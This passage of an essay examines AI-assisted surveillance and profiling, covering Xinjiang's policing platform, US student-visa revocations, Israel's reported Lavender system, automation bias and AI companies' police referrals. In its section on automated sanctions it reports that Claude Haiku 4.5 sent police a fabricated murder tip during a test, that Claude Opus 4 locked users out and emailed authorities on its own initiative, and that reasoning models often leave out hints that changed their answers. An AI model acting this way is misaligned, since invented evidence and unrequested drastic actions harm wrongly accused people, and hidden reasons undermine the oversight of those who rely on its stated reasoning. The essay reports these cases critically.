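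Models can also apply stereotypes about what people feel. Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (*Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, 2026) asked Llama 405B to name the emotion in a scene from the viewpoint of different people. It tended to call negative emotions "shame" when the person was Asian and "guilt" when the person was Hindu. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, so it is unknown how large the problem is in those models.

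### When group membership predicts allegiance

In the biblical Book of Judges, the Gileadites guard a river crossing after a battle and order each man to say "shibboleth". Their enemies, the Ephraimites, cannot pronounce the "sh", and the Gileadites kill those who fail. Abdullah and Orji cite the story as an early example of judging people by how they speak. The test detects where a man comes from, so an Ephraimite who had opposed the war would also fail it.

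Statistical tests of allegiance can work the same way and still look accurate. Suppose a country has a million adults, 100,000 of whom speak a northern language. The Front, the imaginary armed group from an earlier example, has 1,000 supporters, 900 of whom speak that language. A program flags everyone who speaks the language and nobody else.

| | Northern speakers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
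| Supporters flagged | 900 of 900 | 0 of 100 |
| Other people flagged | 99,100 of 99,100 | 0 of 899,900 |

The program has a sensitivity of 90% and an AUC of 0.90, which is higher than the AUC for predicting Americans' politics from Facebook likes. But only 0.9% of its flags are correct. Among northern speakers its AUC is 0.5, so it does no better than chance at distinguishing supporters from non-supporters in that group.

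The same problem arises with religion or nationality when most of a group's supporters share it. If the agency keeps the trait in the model, it is profiling people by something they share with supporters, though nearly all of them have no intention of supporting the group. If the agency removes the trait, measured accuracy will probably fall, and officials may conclude that the trait is necessary. Removing it may not even work, because home towns, surnames and favourite radio stations can reveal it. In Kleinberg and colleagues' proof, the scoring rule does not use which group a person belongs to, and it still cannot treat the groups equally in all three ways.

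Testing a model on the comparison group proposed earlier, non-supporters who share the supporters' language and region, would reveal this weakness. If the model can't rank supporters above these people, its overall AUC does not justify using it on anyone.

Heavier surveillance of a group also raises its rate of false alerts. In Pollanen's hypothetical system, an innocent person matches five suspicious attributes on average and has a 0.02% chance of reaching the 15 that trigger an alert. If innocent members of one minority match ten on average, because the agency watches more of the places where they live and worship, their chance rises to about 8%, which is about 370 times as high.

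### Separate thresholds, better labels and abstention

An agency can equalise false positive rates by setting a different threshold for each group. Pollanen's argument that adjusting thresholds cannot remove the disparity caused by surveillance holds only when one threshold applies to everyone. If the agency required 24 matching attributes to flag someone in the heavily watched minority and 15 to flag anyone else, the minority would have fewer false alerts per person than the rest. The agency would then miss more real targets in the minority, unless surveillance also made those targets match more attributes.

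Chouldechova calculated that, to give Black defendants the same false positive rate and precision as white defendants, COMPAS would have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who were later rearrested, instead of 28%. She prefers, at least in some cases, to let precision differ between groups. But doing this with separate thresholds means that two people with the same score can be treated differently because of their race, which many people would consider unfair in itself.

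Separate thresholds could also correct for biased labels. In the example of the two districts, a score of 30% in A and 20% in B both represent a true risk of 40%, so it would be fair to treat people with those scores alike. But officials would need to know what share of offenders the police miss in each district, and they can't learn that from arrest records.

Better labels address the source of the problem. Convictions exclude some of the arrests that courts reject, but still miss crimes that police never detect. Victim surveys can help estimate how much crime goes unrecorded, but they rarely identify the offender, so they cannot provide a correct label for each defendant.

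Researchers have tried similar corrections for dialect. Kondapally and colleagues trained a model to give tweets in African American English the same ratings it had given their standard English versions. This narrowed some gaps when the model rated tweets one at a time, but the improvement was inconsistent when it compared them. Priest had every complaint rewritten in one plain style before the decision. This cut the education and class gaps by 87 to 94% for GPT-4o-mini, but it reversed two of the gaps in another system and did not make individual decisions more stable. Rewriting would be riskier for judging intent, because it removes slang and exaggeration that may show a threat is a joke.

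*Abstention* means a system gives no answer when it is uncertain and refers the case to a person. This can prevent errors if the person has better evidence or, for example, speaks the dialect. But a model is likely to be uncertain most often about groups that are rare in its training data. Priest found no sign that referring uncertain complaints created a disparity, but he cites earlier research in which abstention magnified disparities. If a border system referred 2% of the majority and 20% of a minority for interviews, members of the minority would be ten times as likely to miss a flight because of an interview, even if the interviewers never made a mistake.

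## How scores have led to sanctions

Some people have faced worse penalties than missing a flight because of an extra interview. Governments have detained and deported people whom software or analysts singled out, and Israeli intelligence officers say their army chose people to bomb this way. The evidence for these cases varies in strength. Leaked documents and the code of a police app show much of how China's system in Xinjiang worked, and sworn testimony shows how American officials chose students to deport. The account of Israel's system comes mainly from anonymous officers, and the army denies it.

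### Xinjiang's policing platform

Police in Xinjiang, a region of western China with about 13 million Turkic Muslims, use a data system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Officials enter information about residents through a mobile app, which also sends them orders to investigate people the platform has flagged. Between January 2018 and February 2019, the campaign group Human Rights Watch (2019) worked out what the app does by examining its code.

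Much of the behaviour the system treated as suspicious is ordinary and legal. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) lists 36 types of people on whom officials had to collect data, including people who had stopped using a smartphone, who seldom socialised with their neighbours, or who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". The platform also alerted officials when someone used an unusual amount of electricity or used a phone registered to somebody else. Officers checked phones for 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp. The app's code shows what officials had to record and investigate, but not how the central platform weighed that information.

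None of these signs is specific to extremism or disloyalty. A family may use more electricity because it has bought a heater. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's leaked *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) suggests that the authorities rarely treated the flags as weak leads, most of which could be dropped after a visit. It reports that the platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017.

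| What officials did | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent them to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| Detained them on criminal grounds | 706 | 3% |
| Put them under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Could not detain them for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |

The last row is a calculation, because the bulletin has no category for people whom officials checked and cleared. Even if officials cleared all 419, they dismissed fewer than 2% of the week's flags, whereas European staff who check passenger records dismissed more than 80%. The counts are not exact, since the prefectures' figures for flagged people add up to 200 more than the stated total.

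The bulletin also explains why officials could not find some of the people. Some had moved or died, others had phones registered under false names, and in some cases one person was using another's identity documents. The bulletin calls people who are hard to check "risks within risks" and orders officials to pursue them, although an analyst might take these problems as signs of poor data. It also orders harsher measures where several people in a group carry several tags, even though a single innocent cause can produce many tags. Officials also had to enter "unreliable" people into the platform for closer monitoring. Even public officials who had been cleared by a check had to write a guarantee.

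Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analysed a later leak, a list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, one of the four prefectures. The platform had flagged one woman for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number. Human Rights Watch called the number and reached her sister.

China disputes this whole account. In a reply reproduced in Inkyfada's *China Cables* (2019), it said "there are no such documents or orders" for detention camps, and described the sites as vocational training centres whose trainees could go home regularly. The ICIJ, the journalists' consortium that published the leak, said that linguists and other experts had verified the papers. China also argued that the measures had worked, saying that Xinjiang was much safer and that tourism had grown by 40% and the economy by more than 6%. If violence did fall, that would be a benefit,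 but it would not show that the people sent to the centres had been dangerous, because detaining a few attackers along with thousands of harmless people would also reduce attacks.

### American visas and pro-Palestinian speech

On 28 February 2025, the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, sent American embassies a cable titled "Catch and Revoke". It told consular officers to monitor visa holders, including those already in the United States, and generally to revoke the visa of anyone they caught misusing it. A week later, the news site Axios reported that the programme would include "AI-assisted reviews" of tens of thousands of student visa holders' social media accounts, to find students who appeared to support Hamas. The same day, Rubio announced that foreign visitors who supported terrorists would face deportation.

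Two academic associations sued, and a nine-day trial in July 2025 showed how officials had picked their targets. The judge's findings of fact in *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio* (Young, 2025) describe a process carried out by people. The Department of Homeland Security told Peter Hatch, who ran an intelligence office within the immigration agency ICE, to review the names on Canary Mission. This anonymously run website lists more than 5,000 people it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. Hatch's office pulled analysts from counterterrorism and other units to form a "Tiger Team". Hatch confirmed in court that at least 75% of the team's leads came from Canary Mission.

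The analysts wrote between 100 and 200 reports on student protests, covering fewer than 5% of the roughly 5,000 people on the list. Their instructions included looking for people "supporting terrorist organizations", but nobody told them what that meant. Hatch testified that they looked for indicators, ranging from statements in support of a terrorist leader to donations, and did not judge whether these amounted to support for terrorism.

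No more senior official made that judgement with better evidence. Another ICE official signed letters he had not written, referring cases to the State Department. John Armstrong, the top consular official there, relied solely on the letters and reports when he recommended that Rubio declare three green-card holders deportable. In his memo on Badar Khan Suri, a researcher at Georgetown University, Armstrong said his department had found no further public information about antisemitic conduct, but he deferred to ICE's assessment and recommended deportation.

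The case of Mahmoud Khalil, a former Columbia University student and green-card holder, moved fastest. ICE finished its report on 6 March and sent its letter on 7 March. On 8 March Armstrong wrote his memo, Rubio approved it and agents arrested Khalil. The letter said that he had been involved in a protest where people distributed flyers written by Hamas, and that this aligned with the president's aim of deporting "Hamas sympathizers". It did not claim that he had distributed any flyers himself, and Young found no evidence that he had. Three days after the arrest, the White House press secretary said that he had distributed them.

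Officials had thus used attendance at a protest as a proxy for support for an organisation. Young observed that even harsh criticism of Israel is not support for Hamas, which needs "something more". Some files did include allegations that went beyond opinions. In a memo, Armstrong accused Mohsen Mahdawi, a Columbia student, of telling protesters to push a group of pro-Israel students. But Armstrong also told Rubio that homeland security officials had given no indication that Mahdawi had provided material support to terrorists.

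Young called the review "essentially frictionless". Officials almost always approved action against the people analysts referred to them, and he saw virtually no evidence that anyone had seriously questioned whether political speech could count as support for terrorism. He concluded that Rubio and the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, had set out to chill the speech of non-citizens.

The government says these cases concern immigration, not speech. Rubio said that nobody has a right to a visa or a green card. He argued that the government would refuse an applicant who announced support for Hamas and a plan to disrupt universities, so it may also remove someone who does those things after arriving. Vice President J.D. Vance said the question was whom Americans allow to "join our national community". Even if the government is right about how much power it should have over non-citizens,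 that does not establish that the people it targeted supported Hamas.

On 22 January 2026, Young declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. He also gave the associations' members a quick way to challenge changes to their immigration status, but an appeals court has put that remedy on hold. The government appealed. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which brought the suit, lists the written arguments as complete and the hearing as not yet scheduled on its case page, *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*. The institute has also posted the government's latest brief, *Government's Response and Reply* (2026), dated 29 October.

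A second court went further in *Stanford Daily Publishing Corporation v. Rubio* (2026). Officials had relied on two legal provisions, one that lets the secretary of state declare someone deportable on foreign policy grounds and another that lets him revoke a visa at his discretion. On 28 August, Judge Noël Wise of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that both violate the Constitution when the government uses them to punish protected speech. *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional* (Spitalniak, 2026) quotes her as writing that freedom of speech "is not the government's to take". The government's lawyers told her they did not dispute Young's findings of fact, so the two sides mainly disagree about the law.

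The role of AI is much less certain. Three trade unions are suing over what they call mass surveillance of non-citizens' opinions. The United Auto Workers' *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the government uses AI to search for disfavoured views and has systems powerful enough to process the online activity of all 55 million visa holders. It quotes the Axios report for its claim about AI-assisted reviews of students' accounts, and cites an ICE purchasing document that says a commercial tool can find patterns that manual searches could not. The purchasing document is evidence of what the agency wanted to buy, but it does not show that a model's output led to any particular arrest. No court has ruled on whether the unions' allegations are true.

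If the allegations are correct, AI would remove the staffing limit that forced the Tiger Team to be selective. Hatch needed analysts from several units to get through 5,000 names. A language model could write a report on every visa holder with a public account, leaving the officials who receive the reports even less time for each.

### Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 reported that Israel's army had used an AI system called Lavender to choose people to kill in Gaza. The report, *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), was based on accounts from six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. They said the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war.

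According to Ynetnews, the officers said that an intelligence unit had checked a random sample of the system's output and found it 90% accurate, and that the army then approved its wide use. If the sample consisted of people the system had marked, 90% is its precision, and about 3,700 of the 37,000 would have been marked wrongly. The figure also depends on what the checkers counted as membership. Abraham's sources said the system sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group, or none.

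One officer said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Opinio Juris' *Lavender Unveiled* (2024) quotes the officer as saying he had "zero added value as a human". The check rested on the assumption that any woman on the list was an error, so it could not catch a man who had been wrongly marked.

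The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied the central claim in a statement to the Guardian. It said it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" or one that predicts whether someone is a terrorist. It said that what reporters had described as a system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to assess the expected harm to civilians.

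These accounts conflict over what the software did, but less over the review. The army described what its rules require and the officers described what they did. Both descriptions can be accurate, because people can break a rule or follow it in 20 seconds. The army's statement gives no error rate or figure for the time analysts spent. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, notes that outsiders cannot fully check the reported claims without access to the army's systems. Both sides agree that people authorised the strikes. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* says that Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons.

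### What human review can correct

Governments often answer criticism of such systems by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. How much protection this gives depends partly on *automation bias*, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it adequately.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with help from a computer that was usually right. When the computer failed to report an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students working without it. When it gave wrong advice, they followed it about 65% of the time, although their instruments showed that it was wrong.

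Experts are also vulnerable to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
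|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. All the radiologists could study the whole scan and had no pressure to approve dozens of cases a day.

People may defer to confident recommendations from humans as well as from software, in which case replacing the software with analysts would not solve the problem. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants. They found no evidence that people followed advice from an algorithm more than the same advice from a human expert. Armstrong, for example, deferred to ICE's assessment of Khan Suri because ICE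 was the investigating agency.

A careful reviewer with no automation bias would still fail to catch many errors if they had no new evidence. Bayes' rule shows why. For a person who has already been flagged,

odds after review = odds before review × p(evidence | target) / p(evidence | innocent person)

where both probabilities refer to flagged people. Suppose that a system flags everyone who attended a certain protest, 1,000 people in all, and that 100 of them support an armed group. A reviewer looks up each person and confirms that they were there. But every flagged person was there, supporter or not, so both probabilities are 1 and the odds do not change. Precision was 10% before the review and is 10% after it. A stricter reviewer who dismissed half of the cases at random would be left with 50 supporters and 450 others, which is still 10%.

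Suppose the reviewer can also see bank records, and 80% of the supporters but only 10% of the others have sent money to an organisation linked to the group. If the reviewer upholds only those cases, 80 supporters and 90 others remain, and precision rises to 47%. That is still too low to justify deporting everyone who remains, but the reviewer has removed 810 of the 900 mistakes.

Reviewers can correct software's factual errors without new evidence if they see the original material and not just a score or summary. They may notice that the software has misread a picture, as school officials in Baltimore County did when they recognised a bag of crisps, or that it has missed the sarcasm in a post. But looking at the original helps only where the software got the facts wrong. In Xinjiang, the record of four foreign calls was apparently accurate, so an official checking it would not have found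 a mistake. Human Rights Watch cleared up the matter by ringing the number.

Reviewers also need permission to reject a flag. European border staff had that permission. In Xinjiang, however, an official who had read that hard-to-check people are "risks within risks" had good reason to fear the consequences of clearing someone.

### Why sanctions hide mistakes

An agency could still discover its errors later if it learned what the people it flagged went on to do, but severe sanctions usually prevent this. Suppose a government detains 1,000 people, ten of whom would otherwise have attacked someone. It records no attacks by them while they are detained. It would also record none if 500 of them would have attacked someone, or if nobody would have. Officials can therefore read the record as proof of success whether the system's precision is 1%, 50% or zero.

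Statisticians call it the *selective labels* problem when a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. ProPublica could count COMPAS's false positives only because many defendants with high scores were free long enough for it to check whether they were arrested again. If judges had jailed all of them, the scores would have been wrong just as often, but the data would not have shown it. Likewise, a deported student leaves the country whose records might have shown that he was harmless, and a man killed in an air strike has no later conduct to record.

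Missed attackers, by contrast, are conspicuous. When Armstrong told Young's court what happens if officials get such decisions wrong, his examples were a firebombing in Colorado, the Boston Marathon bombing and 9/11, all cases of failing to stop an attacker. He had no comparable list of people wrongly deported, because wrongful deportations don't cause such visible events. Officials who learn only from visible mistakes will tend to lower the threshold, whether or not this catches more attackers.

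Information gathered after a sanction can add to the false impression that the scores are accurate. The Xinjiang bulletin told police to look for illegal propaganda and other evidence of crimes while they investigated people the platform had flagged. Some of those searches may have uncovered real offences. But unless police also search a similar number of unflagged homes, nobody can tell whether the flags made them more likely to find offences.

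Courts can supply part of the missing record. By September 2025, judges had ordered Mahdawi and Khan Suri released on bail, and evidence from the trial had shown how little some of the files contained. But these rulings concern whether the detention was lawful, not whether the person was dangerous, and they cover only people who managed to get a lawyer and stay in the country. When someone loses a visa and leaves without contesting it, no court rules on the case or corrects any errors.

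An agency could learn more about mild measures by experiment. For example, it could exempt one in ten flagged people at random from an extra interview and compare what happened to the two groups. Few governments would knowingly exempt suspected terrorists from detention, so severe sanctions, which most need an accurate test, are the hardest to evaluate.

### Effects on lawful speech

People who were never flagged may also change their behaviour to avoid a sanction, which lawyers call a *chilling effect*. The two sides in the Stanford case agreed on a list of examples. One non-citizen editor quit the student newspaper because of their visa status. Others asked the paper to remove their articles, withheld an article about a vigil or refused assignments about Gaza. Sources stopped speaking on the record. A former student, identified only as Jane Doe, stopped attending protests and deleted a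 social media account. She now limits her public support for Palestinians to wearing watermelon earrings, which she can easily take off.

Established academics reacted similarly. Nadje Al-Ali, a green-card holder and professor at Brown University, testified that after Khalil's arrest she cancelled trips abroad, stopped going to protests and abandoned an article about Hamas and Israel. The unions' complaint alleges that citizens also keep quiet online to protect relatives and colleagues who are not citizens.

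The government accepted the Stanford examples as fact, which makes them strong evidence that some people silenced themselves. But they come from people who had reason to sue or testify, so they cannot show how common this is. Measuring that requires data on behaviour before and after people learn they are being watched. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted visits to Wikipedia articles on 48 terrorism-related subjects around June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the scale of American internet surveillance. Monthly views fell from about 3 million to about 2.2 million within two months. Other events may explain part of the drop, and reading is not the same as speaking. But Wikipedia's readers had much less to fear than a student who could lose a visa, so an explicit threat of deportation could well have a larger effect.

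Self-censorship also makes the inference less accurate. People who have lawful opinions and a lot to lose are likely to stop posting, while someone planning an attack may never have posted about it. An agency would then see fewer suspicious posts and might conclude that its programme was working, although the number of attackers had not changed. Going silent can also draw police attention, as in Xinjiang, where police collected data on people because they had stopped using their smartphones.

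## Enforcement by AI models and its legal limits

In the American student-visa cases, people still wrote the reports, signed the letters and made the arrests. A language model could now do much of that work. It could read everything a person has posted, write an assessment of what they intend or support, and trigger an order that suspends their visa or closes their account. The penalty is an *automated sanction* if it follows from the model's output with little or no independent human judgement.

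### What changes when a model builds the case

Lermen and colleagues spent $1 to $4 on each pseudonymous user their agent tried to identify. At that price, assessing a million people would cost $1 million to $4 million, and all 55 million US visa holders $55 million to $220 million. These figures are rough, because judging intent may take more reading than finding a name, but a large government could clearly afford to screen everyone. The United States had spent about $900 million on SPOT, its airport programme, by 2012.

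The high cost of investigations used to protect accuracy as well as privacy. An agency that can afford only 1,000 investigations will start with people it has some reason to suspect, and perhaps 100 of them will be real targets. If it screens a million people to find the same 100 targets, the base rate falls from 10% to 0.01%, so a far larger share of its flags will be false alarms, even though the test is as good as before.

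When many institutions use the same model, they also repeat its mistakes. Suppose that a visa office, a bank, an employer, a landlord and a university each wrongly reject 1% of honest applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject the same honest person is one in ten billion. If they all rely on one model that wrongly rejects the same 1% of people each time, all five will reject 10,000 of every million honest people.

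Using models from different developers may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Similarly, the models in Törnberg's experiment all tended to read more anger into African American English.

A model can also write a page of fluent reasons for a weak inference, making it seem that somebody has investigated. The stated reasons may not be the real ones. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by slipping hints into questions and examining cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may do better, but an official who reads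 only the stated reasons cannot tell whether something unmentioned, such as the writer's dialect, affected the verdict.

An AI model may invent some of the evidence. During a test, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a murder case to the Philadelphia police, as Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*. The tip read, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." There had been no such sighting, but a detective could not have learned that from the wording. Anthropic said that this and similar incidents had minimal real-world impact, and it turned off live internet access for its internal tests.

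Automation also removes officials who might refuse an order. Wang Yongzhi, who ran a county in southern Xinjiang, released more than 7,000 people from the camps without permission, according to internal documents that the New York Times published in 2019. The party punished him only after they had left the camps. He would have had less opportunity to release them if software had issued and renewed the detention orders.

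Developers can train models to refuse some orders, but a model may also take action that nobody ordered. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes tests that gave the model evidence of serious wrongdoing, access to a computer's command line and instructions to take initiative. The model frequently locked users out of systems or emailed the police and the press. Anthropic warned that this could misfire if the evidence was incomplete or misleading. A commentary from the technology publisher O'Reilly argued that such false positives would harm people who are merely curious or unconventional.

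### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that supplies a model can also refuse to let customers use it for surveillance. Anthropic's contracts for national security work prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a significant supply chain risk, and the department then ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

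A reasonable argument supports the department's position. Voters can remove a government and courts can restrain it, but a supplier that decides what the armed forces may do does not answer to either in the same way. A supplier might also change its product during a crisis. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court accepted Anthropic's ability to influence its models as a security risk.

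The court upheld the exclusion on 25 September by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also says the secretary skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

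The ruling concerns what the department may exclude from its supply chain and does not settle whether mass surveillance with AI would be lawful or accurate. "Any lawful use" is a weak limit on practices that legislators have not yet regulated. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans also had a gap, since it would not clearly have protected the foreign students whom officials chose for deportation.

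### What better models could fix

Language models are improving quickly, and some of the errors described so far should become less common. A model that read the Tennessee girl's whole conversation might have recognised the teasing that led to her message. A model can also read Turkish posts in Turkish, without losing the suffix that marks a statement as hearsay.

| Source of error | Would a more capable model help? |
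|---|---|
| Missing context, such as an earlier joke | Yes, if it can see the conversation |
| Poor translation | Yes |
| Somebody else's account | Partly, if the available data can distinguish the two people |
| Rare targets | Only if the false positive rate becomes extremely low |
| No reliable record of people's intentions | No |
| People who change their minds | No, because the change comes after the forecast |

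A better model may make fewer false accusations, but proving this requires cases where the correct answer is known. If annotators label a sarcastic post as support for terrorism, a model that correctly identifies the sarcasm will score worse on that post than one that repeats their mistake.

Someone's later behaviour doesn't reliably show what they intended when they wrote a message. A man may type a sincere threat on Monday and abandon the idea on Tuesday. Even if he never attacks anyone, the model's classification of Monday's message may still have been correct. In the Dutch birth study, even the plans people volunteered did not always match what they did.

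Developers can improve a model's ability to abstain when the evidence is too weak. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, takes the factual questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

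If those rates carried over to 1,000 profiles that a model could not judge correctly, GPT-6.2 Astra would give 590 wrong verdicts and Gemini 4 Argon would give 40. Nobody has shown that they do. Developers can reward a model for declining to answer a test question it would get wrong because they know the right answer, but they usually don't know which verdicts about intent to reward.

Little public evidence exists on how well models judge real people's violent intent. The closest tests from 2025 and 2026 measure other things, such as whether a model can recognise a partly false story or whether it labels a message as angry. These tests do not establish a false positive rate for threats, and several used models that developers have since replaced.

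### Bans and police referrals by AI companies

AI companies already judge their own users' intentions. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains how this works in ChatGPT. Classifiers, reasoning models and other automated tools flag conversations. Trained staff read each flagged conversation in context and may dismiss it, ban the user or escalate the case for a deeper investigation. The company notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people. Users can appeal against a ban. OpenAI acknowledges that automated systems may notice a warning sign "without fully capturing intent or nuance", but gives no error rates.

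Strict criteria for calling the police can have terrible consequences. In June 2025, OpenAI banned an account for violent content but did not alert the police. The following February, the account's owner carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town, as TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI CEO apologizes to Tumbler Ridge community* (2026).

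OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but published no breakdown, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI also gave no baseline for comparison. OpenAI's safety reports are due to begin in early 2027.

The number of referrals alone is very weak evidence of accuracy. Suppose that 500 million people use a chatbot and 500 of them are planning an attack. A classifier that flags 90% of the planners and only 0.01% of everyone else would produce 450 correct flags and about 50,000 wrong ones. Reviewers might then refer 200 people to the police. The company would publish that figure whether all 200 were planners or only 20 were. In the first case, it would have missed 300 planners. In the second, it would have missed 480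 and reported 180 people who were not planning anything.

Referrals for other offences can be easier to check. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. Where an image is itself illegal, reviewers don't have to work out what the user was planning.

When AI companies report threats to law enforcement, investigators sometimes find further evidence. In 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and described waiting for her with a gun outside her gym. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. A detective compared the chats with text messages the analyst had sent her, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu (*前高盛分析师在ChatGPT中表达谋杀意图，被OpenAI上报FBI后被捕*, 2026). The analyst pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation.

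Even this case does not prove that he would have killed her. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that he told ChatGPT he had bought several guns, but that his lawyer said he owned none. The police did not need to settle that question to act, because they had evidence from outside the chat that he had been contacting a woman who had tried to block him.

Two referrals by Anthropic were less clear. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a user who wrote on a Friday in August that he had bought a rifle and named Amodei as his target. Anthropic banned him and called the San Francisco police the following Tuesday. He told a local newspaper that he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* reports that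 the company did not give officers the transcripts, so they could not judge the words for themselves. Anthropic had either waited dangerously long, almost four days, to report a real threat or reported a harmless man to the police.

The second case began on 26 September, when a Florida woman told Claude she would "shoot up" her county sheriff's office. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that automated monitoring flagged the messages, human reviewers read them and Anthropic notified the police. Deputies arrested her, and she faces a felony charge. She said she used AI like a diary. Her statement about the gun gave police good reason to investigate quickly, but whether she intended an attack remains in dispute.

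Brinsa objects that Anthropic's policies don't say what threshold it applies for reporting users, who decides or how quickly they must act. He does not argue that Anthropic should have kept quiet in either case. Legal incentives may also push companies towards reporting too much. Eric Goldman, a law professor, told the San Francisco Standard that a company could face significant liability if it failed to report a crime that then took place. A company that reports a harmless user faces much less public criticism.

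Common Dreams describes Anthropic as building a "pre-crime" system. Its evidence is a job advertisement for an analyst who would try to predict incidents before a crime occurs, and an interview about software that warns staff of protests near travelling executives. This evidence shows that the company monitors lawful protests, which may worry protesters, but not that a model is predicting which individuals will commit crimes.

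Twenty-one prosecutors wrote to AI companies in December 2026, asking them to have humans review high-risk conversations about guns and to report serious threats, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). They also want chatbots to enter a "crisis protocol" when someone shows both an interest in firearms and violent or suicidal intent. The user could not undo it by explaining that the conversation was role play. This would prevent attackers from using fiction as an excuse, but a novelist flagged by mistake would have no way to correct the error in the conversation.

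Companies can reduce some risks without judging anyone's intentions. OpenAI plans to give everyone less detail about past mass attacks. It will also let ChatGPT end conversations that seem fixated on violence, and may temporarily pause an account after several such conversations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). A novelist whose conversation is ended by mistake suffers a small, reversible harm, so these measures can tolerate many more false alarms than an arrest can.

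### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act has banned several kinds of inference since February 2025. Nobody may use AI to predict that a person will commit a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act also bans systems that use biometric data, such as photographs of faces, to infer an individual's political opinions.

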